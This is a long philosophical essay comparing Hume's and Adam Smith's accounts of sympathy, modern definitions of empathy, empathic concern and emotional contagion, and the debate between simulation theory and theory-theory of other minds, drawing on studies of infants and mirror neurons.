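Extensive sympathy certainly conveys more than a feeling. Hume says that it gives the observer a lively notion of "all the circumstances of that person". But the observer enters into the person's life as the observer knows it, and the person may see it quite differently. In Hume's example, horses are about to trample a stranger asleep in a field. Hume says that sympathy would move him to run to help at once, even though the sleeping stranger has no view of the matter.

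### Did Hume abandon limited sympathy?

Some scholars believe Hume introduced extensive sympathy to replace the limited kind. Cunningham calls this the abandonment thesis and considers Jennifer Herdt's version the most detailed. Herdt warns readers not to treat Hume's first description of sympathy as his final account. In the third book, Hume writes that "our sentiments of virtue depend" on extensive sympathy, and near the end he speaks of an "extensive sympathy with mankind" as the source of the moral sense. Herdt finds this reliance on extensive sympathy reasonable, because to judge an action we have to see how its effects fit into people's whole situation. If Herdt is right, the standpoint reading is much stronger, because Hume's moral theory would rest on sympathy with whole persons.

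Cunningham argues against the thesis on several grounds. Hume gives no hint in the section on pity that he has just found the basis of his ethics. He leaves extensive sympathy out of his discussion of pity in the later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, and his later works typically refer to the immediate, limited kind. Cunningham's main objection is that "extensive" has a different meaning in each book. In the second book, sympathy extends through time over one person's life, and only when the first impression is exceptionally strong. In the third, it extends across society to anyone whom an action affects. An observer could share the present pain of a thousand people without considering what any of them will feel next week. Hume also uses "extensive benevolence" and "extensive generosity" in the social sense.

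The argument about the word is convincing, and without those two passages Herdt has little direct evidence. But Cunningham draws one contrast too sharply. He says that Hume concentrated on inferences from a person's expression back to his feeling until the third book, and first considered forward inferences there, from an action to the feelings it will cause. Yet in the second book, the observer of the man who bears his misfortune calmly already reasons forward from the misfortune to the sorrow, so Hume did not have to change his theory to include inferences from situations as well as expressions.

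He also doesn't treat the two kinds of sympathy as rivals, since extensive sympathy begins as limited sympathy and differs only in having surplus vivacity. Cunningham adds that limited sympathy may suit moral judgement better, because a simple, automatic response should vary less between observers.

### Smith's imagined change of places

*The Theory of Moral Sentiments* opens with a man whose brother is on the rack. The man cannot perceive what his brother feels, and his imagination can copy only the impressions of his own senses. Smith concludes that he can form an idea of his brother's pain only by imagining himself in the same situation, "enduring all the same torments". He then feels something like the pain, though more weakly, and the strength of the feeling depends on the "vivacity or dulness" of what he imagines. This sounds much like Hume, but Hume's observer infers a feeling and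 then comes to have it, whereas Smith's observer first imagines the situation and learns from that what the feeling is like.

As evidence, Smith points out that people draw back their own leg when they see a blow about to fall on someone else's. A crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope writhes and twists as he does. The crowd might be mimicking the dancer, but drawing back the leg is harder to explain that way, because the blow has not landed and there is no pain to copy yet.

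Smith also noticed that some expressions do not spread. A furious man is more likely to turn strangers against himself than against his enemies, because they can see the people he threatens but don't know what provoked him. Even with grief, people first ask "What has befallen you?", and until they get an answer they feel more curiosity and vague unease than sympathy. Smith therefore held that sympathy comes less from seeing a passion than from seeing the situation that causes it.

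This leads Smith to some of the same examples as Hume, including the blush. Smith says the observer blushes because he can't help feeling how embarrassed he would be if he had behaved so absurdly. In another of Smith's examples, a man who has lost his reason "laughs and sings perhaps", with no idea that anything is wrong. Onlookers are appalled because they imagine being in that condition while still having the reason to understand it. A mother whose baby is ill adds her own fears for its future to what it suffers, although the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. People even pity the dead for losing the sunlight and lying in a cold grave. Smith calls this an illusion, which comes from lodging "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies".

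In all these cases, the observer imagines being in the other person's place but keeps his own mind. In the last part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, however, Smith describes the observer imagining that he is the other person. He is answering philosophers who trace every sentiment to self-love, and who might say that sympathy is selfish because the observer only imagines his own misfortune. Smith gives the example of a man who has lost his only son. To share the father's grief, Smith writes, he considers what he would suffer if he were really the father, rather than what he would suffer if he had a son who died, and so "I change persons and characters". He adds that a man can sympathize with a woman in childbirth, though he can't imagine suffering her pains in his own person.

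Smith's two descriptions of sympathy conflict. An observer who exchanged characters with the madman would laugh and sing along with him, and one who became the dead man would feel nothing. So Smith's early examples work only if the observer remains himself, while his answer to the charge of selfishness requires the observer to become the other person. Psychologists now test the two separately, using imagine-self and imagine-other instructions.

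Smith may have thought the change was a matter of degree. In an earlier version of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the brother of the man on the rack becomes "in some measure him", and in a later one "in some measure the same person with him". Smith also says observers never quite forget that they are not the sufferer, and that this weakens their feeling and changes its character. The two people's feelings "will never be unisons" but can harmonize.

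Smith thought that the target of sympathy changes places too, and that a person in distress calms down because he keeps imagining how he looks to those around him, who are less upset about his troubles than he is. On this view, the patient should become less afraid when the visitor comes in. Hume's comparison of minds to mirrors suggests that a terrified visitor would make the patient more afraid. Smith's prediction depends on the visitor being calmer than the patient, so both could be right about different visitors.

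### When the patient is calm

Suppose the patient lies quietly and chats with the assistants while the irons heat. On the contagion reading, the visitor should be calm too, because the patient's voice and face show no fear for him to catch.

Hume's own examples suggest the opposite. The visitor sees the irons and imagines the fear they usually cause, so he becomes afraid on behalf of a patient who isn't afraid. If he notices the patient's calm, he admires the patient and pities him more.

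Smith's prediction depends on how the visitor imagines changing places with the patient. He will be afraid if he imagines himself on the table, but he should be calm if he imagines being this particular man, who is brave. Elsewhere in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith describes another reaction, mostly admiration. He thought spectators share very little of another person's bodily pain, so when a man cries out, they cannot go along with him and tend to despise him. When a man endures torture without a groan, his composure matches their lack of feeling, and they admire him. Smith would expect the visitor to respect the calm patient, whereas Hume would also expect him to be more upset.

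Smith thought that people who faint at operations do so chiefly because the sight is new to them. Anyone who has watched a dozen dissections and as many amputations, he says, sees every later operation with great indifference. The hospital porter fits this description exactly, although Smith has to bring in novelty as a separate cause. The porter was already a problem for Hume, and the appeal to a general rule makes that problem worse.

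A different visitor would make the two accounts easier to tell apart. An old soldier who has been through several operations may no longer fear them, but know that almost everyone else does. By Hume's general rule, he should form a lively idea of fear when he sees the irons and begin to feel afraid himself. In Smith's early examples, the observer imagines himself in the other person's place but keeps his own mind, so the soldier would picture himself on the table and feel little. If he tried instead to imagine being the patient, as Smith later recommends, his reaction would depend on how well he knew the patient.

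The two philosophers sometimes agree. If the patient is a small child who doesn't know what the irons are for, both expect this ignorance to increase the visitor's pity. In both accounts, the visitor sees the irons differently from the child.

### A situation more than a standpoint

When Smith's book came out, Hume objected to its claim that sympathy is always pleasant, even with grief. If that were so, he wrote in a letter of July 1759 that Cunningham quotes, "An Hospital would be a more Entertaining Place than a Ball". He insisted that a sympathetic passion is a "reflex Image" of the original and must be painful if the original is. That sounds like the contagion reading, and it may have been how Hume summed up his own view twenty years after the *Treatise*. But this summary doesn't cover his earlier example of blushing for a fool who feels no shame, because there is no original passion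 for the blush to reflect.

Hume's examples do not fully support the phrase "transfer of a standpoint". "Transfer" is wrong for the fool and the sleeping stranger, who do not have the feeling that the observer has for them. "Standpoint" fits the miser, and perhaps a few other cases in which the observer catches both a feeling and the opinion behind it. Usually, though, Hume's observer responds to the target's situation and feels what people in general would feel there. This will often be correct, since most people do fear hot irons. But a patient may be less afraid of the irons than of living on as a burden to his daughter. A visitor could infer that fear and come to share it, like any other, if the patient mentioned it, but would otherwise go on fearing the irons for him.

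## Empathy, sympathy, contagion and distress told apart

A visitor who fears the irons on behalf of a patient whose real worry is becoming a burden to his daughter is clearly reacting to the patient, but it isn't obvious what to call the reaction. Psychologists once called almost any such reaction empathy. In 1969 the psychologist Stotland defined empathy as reacting emotionally to the perception that someone else is having an emotion or is about to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that envy and enjoyment of someone else's misfortune both fit this definition. Since the 1980s psychologists have mostly distinguished four reactions, much as the German philosopher Max Scheler had done decades earlier.

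### Four reactions to someone in trouble

Emotional contagion means catching a feeling from others without realising that it came from them. Someone sitting among nervous patients may grow nervous too and think that coffee is the cause. In empathy, the observer has a feeling like the target's because of the target's state or situation, and knows whose feeling he is sharing. Empathic concern, which most writers now call sympathy, means caring about the target's welfare for the target's sake. Personal distress is self-focused discomfort at another's suffering. According to Batson's research, people in this state feel "alarmed", "upset" or "troubled".

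| | Is it like the target's state? | What causes it? | Whose does the observer take it to be? | What is it about? | Does it include a wish for the target's good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Yes | The target's feeling, as it shows in face, voice or behaviour | His own | Anything, or nothing in particular | No |
| Empathy | Yes, on most definitions | The target's state or situation | The target's, which he shares | Whatever the target's feeling is about | Writers disagree |
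| Empathic concern | Not necessarily | The target's apparent need | His own, on the target's behalf | The target | Yes |
| Personal distress | Not necessarily | The target's suffering | His own | The observer | No |

One person can have several of the feelings in the table at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a guest at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine how the parents feel and be sorry for them. He may also resent having to be there when he has important things to do.

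### Must the feelings match?

A narrow definition of empathy comes from de Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*. On their account, an observer empathizes only if:

1. the observer is in an affective state, such as an emotion;
2. this state has the same form as the target's affective state;
3. observing or imagining the target's state brought it about;
4. the observer knows that the target is the source of it.

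On this definition, someone who works out that a friend is anxious but feels nothing isn't empathizing, and neither is someone who feels sorry for a jealous friend without feeling jealous. A baby that cries because other babies are crying isn't empathizing either if it doesn't know that its distress comes from them.

The usual example of emotional contagion is a baby that cries when it hears another baby cry. An early experiment by Simner found that three-day-old infants cried most when they heard the cry of an infant about their own age, and less when they heard white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes in a review of such experiments that infants respond differently to recordings of their own cries and of another infant's. This counts against the idea that newborns simply can't tell themselves from others, although telling two sounds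 apart takes much less than knowing that one is upset because someone else is. *Self-regulation and Beyond* adds that the second baby does not mistakenly believe that the first baby's cry is its own, since such a belief would not explain why it starts to cry.

Other researchers doubt that the baby catches a feeling, since it may just be reacting to an unpleasant noise, as adults do to fingernails on a blackboard. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, tested this with 313 infants aged ten to eleven months in Uganda and the United Kingdom. The infants heard minute-long recordings of crying, laughing, babbling and a siren edited to rise and fall in loudness as crying does. A thermal camera measured the temperature of their noses, which changes with emotional arousal. It changed more when they heard crying or laughing than when they heard the siren, and their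 behaviour also showed a stronger reaction to crying than to the siren.

So the unpleasantness of the noise doesn't seem to fully explain how ten-month-olds react. But the researchers counted both warming and cooling, so the temperatures show that the infants were aroused, but not that they felt what the crying infant felt. Ten-month-olds have also had time to learn what crying means, so the newborn case remains uncertain. In *The Nature of Empathy*, Spaulding, Svetlova and Read accept that contagion is present at birth, but note that not everyone agrees. They think empathy begins in the second year, when children also start to recognize themselves in mirrors.

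Two people do not empathize with each other merely because a common cause makes them feel the same. Suppose that everyone at a funeral loved the dead woman and is grieving for her. Their feelings match, but each person's grief may come from her death and not from anyone else's grief. De Vignemont and Jacob (2012), in *What Is It like to Feel Another’s Pain?*, exclude such cases by requiring that the target's state cause the observer's.

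This requirement may be too strict. *What is empathy for?* gives a counterexample in which two people are waiting in a laboratory for electric shocks. One goes into a soundproof room, and the other imagines what is happening there and comes to feel much the same. It seems natural to call this empathy, although the feelings of the person in the room have had no effect on the person outside. De Vignemont and Singer's earlier wording handles the case better because it allows imagination to bring the feeling about. The looser wording is also needed to count the visitor to the operating room as empathizing. If he infers the patient's fear from the irons alone, the irons caused both men's fear, and the patient's fear didn't cause the visitor's.

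A person can also meet the conditions by accident. De Vignemont and Jacob describe a woman who catches a man's anxiety without knowing why she feels anxious, and then hears from a third person that he is anxious. They argue that she does not empathize with him, even if her psychoanalyst explains the connection between his anxiety and hers, because empathy requires that sharing his anxiety contribute to her understanding of it.

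de Vignemont and Singer leave open how close the match must be. Perhaps both feelings only have to be unpleasant, or perhaps they must also agree in strength and in their components. Pain has at least two components, the sensation of a certain intensity at a certain place in the body and the unpleasantness. De Vignemont and Jacob imagine a small boy getting a vaccination in the shoulder. His six-year-old sister sees the needle go in and tenses up, as if expecting it in her own shoulder, and they call this contagious pain. His mother shares the unpleasantness without feeling it anywhere in particular, and they call this empathetic pain. The nurse just feels sorry for him.

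De Vignemont and Jacob support the distinction with two groups of experiments. When people saw a needle go deep into someone's hand, the corresponding muscle in their own hand was inhibited. In brain-imaging studies of people who knew that someone else was in pain, including a 2004 study by Singer and colleagues, only the areas associated with unpleasantness were active. But Michael and Fardo argue in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?* that the available data do not favour this theory over its rivals. The word "contagious" is also a little misleading, because a six-year-old who braces for someone else's injection still knows who is getting it.

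### The dying child and the delighted one

Suppose a child is playing happily, unaware that he has a fatal illness. An adult who knows about the illness watches him and feels sad. On de Vignemont and Singer's definition this cannot be empathy, because the child isn't sad. But the psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that the observer's feelings fit the other person's situation better than they fit the observer's own. On his definition the adult does empathize, at least if the child would be sad once he understood his situation.

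Hume's captive infant prince, who doesn't know what danger he is in, is a similar case. If such cases count as empathy, people can empathize with someone without sharing anything in that person's mind. A psychologist who measured empathy in Hoffman's way would find out whether people respond to each other's circumstances, but not whether they understand how the other person feels. For some purposes, responding to circumstances is what matters. A doctor telling the child's parents the diagnosis would do well to think about how they were going to feel, not only about how cheerful they were when they came in.

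de Vignemont and Jacob think that Hoffman's definition fits what they call sympathy better than empathy. This seems right for the dying child, since the adult is most naturally sad for him. It seems less right for Hume's fool. People can blush for a man they would be happy never to see again, and their embarrassment suits his situation better than their own. Hoffman's definition covers the blush, but the blush is neither a shared feeling nor a wish for the man's good.

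A parent who is glad that a child is glad presents the opposite problem, because here the feelings match. Suppose a girl is delighted with a snail she has found, and her father is delighted because she is. He has a feeling that resembles hers, he has it because he sees her delight, and he knows this, so he seems to meet all four of de Vignemont and Singer's conditions. But he is pleased that she is happy, and may have no interest in the snail that pleases her.

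The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Sober and Wilson and also Maibom, would exclude the father by requiring that both feelings have the same object. If he is glad because he wants his daughter to be happy, he is responding to the world as he sees it. To empathize, he would have to be glad about what makes her glad. This requirement seems worth adding, because without it a parent who wants his child to be happy would count as empathizing even if he couldn't understand the child's enthusiasms at all.

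*What is Sympathy?* (Malbois, 2022) describes Alma, who has lost her grandmother, and her friend Julia, who feels sorry for her. Both are sad about the same death, but Alma is sad about losing her own grandmother and Julia about her friend's loss. Julia is not empathizing, because that would require her to feel the loss from Alma's point of view while remembering that it is Alma's.

### For someone's sake

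Julia's feeling is close to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls sympathy. In the definition Malbois quotes, sympathy responds to an apparent threat or obstacle to someone's good, has that person as its object, and involves concern for them for their own sake.

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) distinguishes wanting someone's welfare for itself from wanting it for that person's sake. People can come to want money for itself, having first associated it with the things it buys. In principle, someone could come to want another person's welfare in the same way, or on a whim, without caring about the person. If things then went badly for the other person, he would be frustrated at not getting what he wanted, while someone who cared would be sad on that person's behalf. For Darwall, caring about someone includes wanting good things for them, but also involves emotions and a readiness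 to attend to them.

Malbois thinks that whether a feeling is sympathetic depends on its focus, meaning the person or thing whose importance to the observer makes sense of the feeling. Having another person as its object is not enough, since contempt has that too. One of her characters, Sirius, is afraid that his ex-partner will be hurt while wingsuit flying, but only because he needs someone to look after the children next weekend. The object of his fear is his ex-partner, but its focus is his own plans. Another character, Eloise, worries for her children's sake about being injured in a plane crash, so her worry is about herself but focuses on the children.

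Malbois defines sympathy as any emotion focused on another person. Her definition and Maibom's both include being happy for someone, so the father of the girl with the snail sympathizes with her if he is glad for her sake. Darwall's definition excludes his gladness because nothing threatens her good. This disagreement seems largely verbal, and Malbois herself recommends choosing the most useful definition.

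Darwall's example of severe depression shows that empathy and concern differ in more than name. A depressed woman may feel that she is worthless and that it doesn't matter what happens to her. Someone who empathizes with her imagines how worthless she feels, while someone who sympathizes with her sees her and her welfare as important. The more fully an observer takes up her standpoint, the less her welfare will seem to matter from there, so his concern has to come from his own view of her.

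The expert torturer is a harder case for people who think of empathy as kind. If he only knows what hurts his victim most, de Vignemont and Singer would say he is reading the victim's mind, not empathizing. But if he also feels a little of the pain himself and uses it as a guide, he could meet all their conditions for empathy while wanting the pain to get worse. The philosopher Dan Zahavi, who defines empathy as a way of experiencing other people's states as theirs, accepts that a torturer might rely on it. *Into Your (S)Kin* objects that most people think empathy implies some goodwill towards the other person, and that a definition should respect this.

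de Vignemont and Jacob do build goodwill into their definition, since they require the observer to care about the target's emotional life. They do so partly because of an experiment by Singer and colleagues (2006), in which volunteers played a game with one fair partner and one unfair one and then saw both of them receive painful stimulation. Men and women alike showed empathic brain activity when the fair partner was in pain. When the unfair partner was in pain, the women still showed it but the men did not.

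The experiment suggests that how people feel about someone affects whether they empathize, not that caring is part of empathy. The women's response to a partner who had cheated them counts slightly against making caring a requirement, although they may still have cared about that partner a little. Defining empathy to include caring also partly settles in advance whether empathy leads to concern, which experiments ought to answer. It seems better to say that the torturer may have empathy but lacks concern.

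### How another's pain can please

In the men whose empathic response disappeared, activity rose in brain areas associated with reward, and it rose most in the men who said they wanted revenge. Hume would not have called this malice, which he defines in *Of compassion* as joy in the misery of others "without any friendship or enmity". He calls ill will towards someone who has injured us revenge. Malice puzzled him more, because sympathy, as he described it, ought to make the misery of others painful to us.

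Hume's explanation, in *Of malice and envy*, starts from the observation that people judge things more by comparison than by their real worth. If a man heats one hand and cools the other, the same water will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. He thought something similar happens with everything people think about. Each object arouses an emotion in proportion to its size, and a large emotion that follows a small one is stronger than usual. Because people are used to larger objects arousing stronger emotions, they suppose that the object itself is larger.

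People also judge their own happiness by comparing themselves with others, because they have no fixed measure of it. Hume concludes that "the misery of another gives us a more lively idea of our happiness" and so pleases us, while another's happiness makes us more aware of our misery and so hurts. He calls this "a kind of pity reverst", and derives two passions from it. In envy, someone else's present enjoyment makes our own seem smaller. Malice is a desire to harm someone who has not provoked us, in order to enjoy the comparison.

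As evidence, Hume points out that people envy those who are close to them in rank or ability. A common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, and a poet seldom envies a philosopher. Hume explains that comparison needs some relation between the things compared. A Welsh horse looks smaller beside a Flemish horse, but not beside a mountain. He thinks this is also why travellers lavishly praised the Chinese and Persians but criticised neighbouring nations, which were rivals of their own country.

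Hume also describes people who turn malice on themselves. A man who enjoys himself while his friend is suffering feels the friend's trouble more keenly because of the contrast, and may seek discomfort to escape that contrast. A mourner who can't bring himself to eat a good dinner might be an example.

This account leaves Hume with two opposite effects of the same sight. He says that another person's pain is painful to us when we consider it in itself, and pleasant when we compare it with our own condition. Resemblance and nearness strengthen both sympathy and comparison, so they can't explain why a patient waiting his turn feels terror at another man's operation instead of relief that his own is a smaller one. In *Of the mixture of benevolence and anger with compassion and malice*, Hume says that we feel pity when the imagination enters deeply into the other person's feelings, and malice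 when it compares them with ours. This describes the difference but doesn't yet explain what makes the imagination do one or the other.

### Benevolence as a separate instinct

If another person's pain can please us, the wish to relieve it needs a separate explanation. In *Of benevolence and anger*, Hume observes that pride is a pure feeling and moves people to nothing further, whereas those who love someone want that person to be happy. He argues that this desire is distinct from love, because people can love someone for a considerable time without thinking about that person's happiness or misery, and the desire arises only when they do think of it.

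Hume treats benevolence, the desire for the loved person's happiness, as a separate passion that accompanies love "by the original constitution of the mind". He sees no contradiction in a creature whose love came with a desire to make the loved person miserable. Darwall and Malbois could not separate concern from sympathy in this way, because for them concern is part of the feeling. In Hume's theory, love is directed at the person and benevolence at that person's happiness, so only the two together come close to what Darwall means by caring for someone.

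Pity imitates this pair of passions. Hume calls it a "concern" for the misery of others, felt even for strangers, and a desire for their happiness. Pity is therefore Hume's closest term to empathic concern. But he regards it as secondary, a passion that Humean sympathy produces in people who did not already love the sufferer.

### Where Humean sympathy falls

Prinz writes in *Against Empathy* that what Hume called sympathy is what people now call empathy, because Hume meant having another person's emotion, whatever that emotion is. "Empathy" is the best single translation, and it fits the visitor in the surgery scene, who feels a terror resembling the patient's fear and knows the fear is the patient's.

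However, several of Hume's examples don't fit. The blush for the fool counts as empathy only on Hoffman's definition. A cheerful face can raise someone's spirits without his noticing why, which looks like contagion. Opinions also pass from person to person in Hume's account, whereas de Vignemont and Singer limit empathy to affective states. Some philosophers also use "empathy" for sharing a person's beliefs and values, but they usually mean taking up a perspective, which Hume's observer seldom does.

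The order of events can differ too. Hume's visitor infers the patient's fear before he feels any himself. His own fear may show him more vividly what the patient is going through, but he already knows the patient is afraid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes Humean sympathy as a way of knowing, in which one person knows what another is experiencing because she experiences it too.

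The main difference is that Hume's "sympathy" names a process, while the modern terms name states that an observer may be in when the process is over. If the visitor feels the fear and keeps in mind that it is the patient's, he is empathizing. If the fear is so strong that he loses track of this, Malbois would expect him to feel personal distress and want to look after himself. If the fear leads him to wish the patient well, he has something like empathic concern. And if he starts comparing the patient's condition with his own, he may simply be relieved that he isn't the patient.

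## Perspective-taking and mere prediction

A visitor who fears for the patient is usually right that the patient is afraid, but he could have been right without feeling anything or even going to the hospital. Suppose a clerk's register of operations lists 190 of the last 200 patients as frightened. The clerk can then forecast that tomorrow's patient will be afraid, and be about 95 per cent sure of it. The visitor, who has never seen the register, makes the same forecast by imagining himself on the table while the irons heat. If both are right, it isn't obvious what the visitor's effort has added.

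Perhaps the visitor can use imagination to deal with cases that the register leaves out, such as a patient who has smelled gin on the surgeon's breath. But this may only mean that the clerk needs better records, or a good general theory of what frightens people.

Or perhaps the difference is that the visitor knows what the fear is like, but most clerks have been afraid and can remember it without putting themselves in anyone's place. A clerk who had never been afraid would be like Mary, a neuroscientist in a story by the philosopher Frank Jackson that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Mary grew up in a black and white room and doesn't know what it feels like to see red. The clerk's forecasts would be as accurate as ever, but he wouldn't know how the fear felt.

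Some philosophers go further and claim that perspective-taking is how people ordinarily learn about other minds, or that it reveals something about those minds that no prediction could.

### The argument from analogy

When Lipps proposed that people recognize anger by inwardly imitating an angry face, philosophers widely saw only one other way to explain knowledge of other minds. This was the argument from analogy, which they associated with John Stuart Mill. It assumes that people know their own minds directly and have to infer everything about other minds from behaviour. A visitor who used it would reason like this:

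1. The patient is trembling.
2. When I tremble like that, fear is the cause.
3. The patient's behaviour is like mine, so it has a similar inner cause.
4. Therefore the patient is afraid.

The third step assumes that the patient has a mind like the visitor's. Lipps argued in 1907 that someone who knew only his own mind could not even form this thought. He would have to start from his own fear and arrive at a fear that was "absolutely different" because it belonged to someone else. A more obvious objection is that one's own case is slim evidence about everyone else, but more evidence would not remove the difficulty Lipps raised, which is in understanding the conclusion. The clerk has the same difficulty, because he can't count frightened patients until he understands what it would be for someone else to be frightened.

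The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Ludwig Wittgenstein's later criticism more penetrating. Wittgenstein traced the problem to the idea that each person learns what fear is only by feeling it. If that were so, a fear that I do not feel would make no sense to me. Lipps's own theory has the same problem, because inner imitation gives the visitor a feeling of his own, and Lipps did not explain why the visitor does more than project that feeling onto the patient.

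### Applying a theory, or serving as the model

In the 1980s philosophers and psychologists took up the more empirical question of how people actually predict one another. On one view, people apply a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example of a law such a theory might contain. If someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, he will decide to take that action. A visitor who knew that the patient wanted to live, and that he believed only the operation would save him, could deduce that he would stay on the table. Supporters of this view think people know these laws tacitly and so need not be able to recite them. Some think children discover the laws by testing hypotheses, as scientists do, while others think much of the theory is innate.

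Simulation does without the laws. To predict what a patient will do if he thinks that the surgeon is drunk, the visitor would:

1. pretend to have the patient's beliefs and aims, including the belief that the surgeon is drunk;
2. keep out any beliefs of his own that the patient doesn't share, such as his knowledge that the surgeon has just refused a glass of wine;
3. feed the pretended beliefs and aims into his own decision-making, which he runs "off-line", so that it produces a decision without making him act on it;
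4. ascribe that decision to the patient.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two critics of simulation theory, compare predicting people from a theory and predicting them by simulation to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can work it out from aerodynamics or test a model. Someone simulating another person doesn't have to build a model, because he can use himself as the model.

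Hume's account of opinions did not include setting one's own beliefs aside. A visitor who does this while simulating the patient's thinking can reason from the patient's opinion without adopting it. Setting one's own beliefs aside takes effort, and people often project them onto others by mistake. Simulation theorists count these errors as evidence for their view.

Young children seem to find it especially hard to predict what someone with a false belief will do. In one test, a doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. When experimenters ask where Sally will look for the ball, four-year-olds generally say the basket, but three-year-olds do not. Many psychologists concluded that three-year-olds have no concept of a false belief, and so lack part of a theory of mind. Robert Gordon, one of the first simulation theorists, noticed that autistic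 children, many of whom engage in little pretend play, also made mistakes on such tests. He suggested that understanding others depends on the ability to pretend.

Later experiments weakened the case for a missing concept. According to the reference article *Simulation Theory*, three-year-olds sometimes pass when the task is simpler, so their failures may come from limits of memory or self-control. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested fifteen-month-old infants without asking them questions. The infants watched an actor hide a toy, which then moved to another box. They looked longer, as infants do at something unexpected, when the actor reached for the toy in its new location without having seen it move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a disagreement about what this means. Alvin Goldman and a colleague suggest that the infants imagine the world as the actor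 sees it, without judging that she has a belief. These findings remove a main argument that older children and adults theorize about other minds, though they don't establish that older children and adults simulate them.

### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Gordon, Goldman and Jane Heal were the first to defend simulation at length, but they disagree about what it involves. Goldman's version has three stages. The visitor imagines the patient's situation and enters a state like fear. He notices this state by introspection and classifies it as fear. Then he judges that the patient is afraid.

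Gordon rejects both the introspection and the inference from oneself to someone else. He thinks the visitor can "recenter" his imagination so that "I" refers to the patient, much as an actor becomes a character. This recalls Smith's claim to "change persons and characters" with the grieving father. To find out what the patient believes, the visitor asks, in the patient's role, whether the surgeon is drunk, rather than looking into his own mind. If the answer is yes, he concludes that the patient believes the surgeon is drunk.

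As the philosopher Peter Carruthers objects, this works much better for beliefs than for other states. It is hard to see how the visitor could learn what the patient intends, or whether he is merely wondering about something, by answering a question about the world. *Simulation Theory* adds that being afraid in imagination does not amount to believing that someone else is afraid. Gordon would answer that people can represent another's state without making a judgement about it. That may be true while the visitor is imagining himself as the patient, but he eventually has to remember that the patient is the one having the operation.

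Heal thinks that simulation works only where one thought leads to another by giving a reason for it. The visitor can work out what the patient will decide if the patient thinks the surgeon is drunk. But if the patient has taken a large dose of opium, the visitor needs to know what opium does to people, and he cannot find this out by imagining. He could take some himself, but Heal would not count that as simulation.

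All three had to answer an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If Dennett pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do in a high wind, his answer would depend on what he knew about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. If he was right, simulation would just be theorizing. Goldman replied that a person is built much like another person, and not like a bridge. If the visitor starts from the patient's beliefs and aims, and their minds work the same way, the visitor should reach the same result as the patient without knowing how either mind works.

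This explains how simulation could succeed but not why the visitor should trust it. Bohlin thinks the visitor needs some evidence that he and the patient are alike, and finds a source of it in Hume's list of things that make sympathy easier or harder, such as country, friendship, distance and self-interest. The visitor can use the list to judge how good a model of the patient he is and to correct for differences. He would have less reason to rely on himself if the patient were a Zen monk trained to be insensitive to pain. Bohlin argues that this takes only rules of thumb about similarity and no theory of how minds work. That seems right, though it supports part of Dennett's view, since the visitor needs some general knowledge about people to do more than guess.

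Heal thought the danger was greater than this. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal (1994) imagines unhooking her heart and using it to make predictions about other people's. To find out how the heart of someone who has climbed three flights of stairs responds, she would give her own heart pretend inputs and get the answer "120 to the minute". Each feature of her heart, such as its size or muscle strength, would affect a whole group of answers, just as each axiom of a theory does. On the definition of tacit knowledge she was considering, this would be enough to give her a tacit theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, anyone who ran their own mind off-line would have a tacit theory of minds, and simulation theorists and theory theorists would have nothing left to disagree about.

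Heal therefore stopped treating simulation as a claim about mechanisms in the brain. She claims that the ability to think about thoughts extends the ability to think about their subject matter. She thinks that anyone who wants to follow a banker's reasoning has to reason about bank rates, whereas on the rival picture knowing about bank rates would be no help in dealing with someone's thoughts about them. *Rethinking Co cognition* reports that she later named this way of following someone's reasoning "co-cognition", and kept "off-line simulation" for the hypothesis about mechanisms.

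### What mirror neurons show

Goldman, by contrast, welcomed evidence about the brain. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma found some of the most famous evidence by accident while recording from neurons in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys. Some of these neurons fired when a monkey grasped an object. Between trials, the researchers noticed that some of the same neurons also fired when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter set out the next object. Further experiments confirmed that certain neurons, which became known as mirror neurons, respond both when a monkey does something and when it sees someone else do it.

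Researchers have since found similar overlaps in human brains, though usually by scanning whole areas instead of recording from single cells. In 2003, Wicker and colleagues showed people films of disgusted faces and then had them inhale foul smells. The left anterior insula responded to both. Goldman took this as evidence for what *Both of Us Disgusted in My Insula* calls unmediated resonance, in which seeing the face directly triggers weak activity in the brain areas that underlie the emotion. This is close to Lipps's inner imitation, but doesn't require the observer's face to move.

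Brain damage provides better evidence, because it can show what happens when the overlapping area stops working. Goldman and Chandra Sripada reviewed studies of patients who could no longer properly feel fear, disgust or anger. These patients also had trouble recognizing the same emotion in other people's faces, although they still understood what it was. It would be hard to explain why the two abilities fail together if people recognized emotions just by applying a theory. Huntington's disease, which can impair both the experience of disgust and the ability to see it in a face, fits this pattern. But people with the disease can still identify disgust from things they see other than faces. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people use both simulation and theory.

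The evidence about actions is weaker. Suppose the patient reaches for the surgeon's arm. He may want to hold on to it or push it away, and the movement may look the same at first. Critics such as Gergely Csibra and Pierre Jacob think that the observer works out the aim by other means, and that mirroring follows. In Jacob's version, the mirror system starts from an intention that the observer has already identified and predicts the next movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experiments mostly show mirroring and understanding occurring together, so they don't establish which comes first. According to its 2017 revision, no known study had disrupted a monkey's mirror neurons to see whether its understanding suffered, and the evidence from human brain damage was inconclusive.

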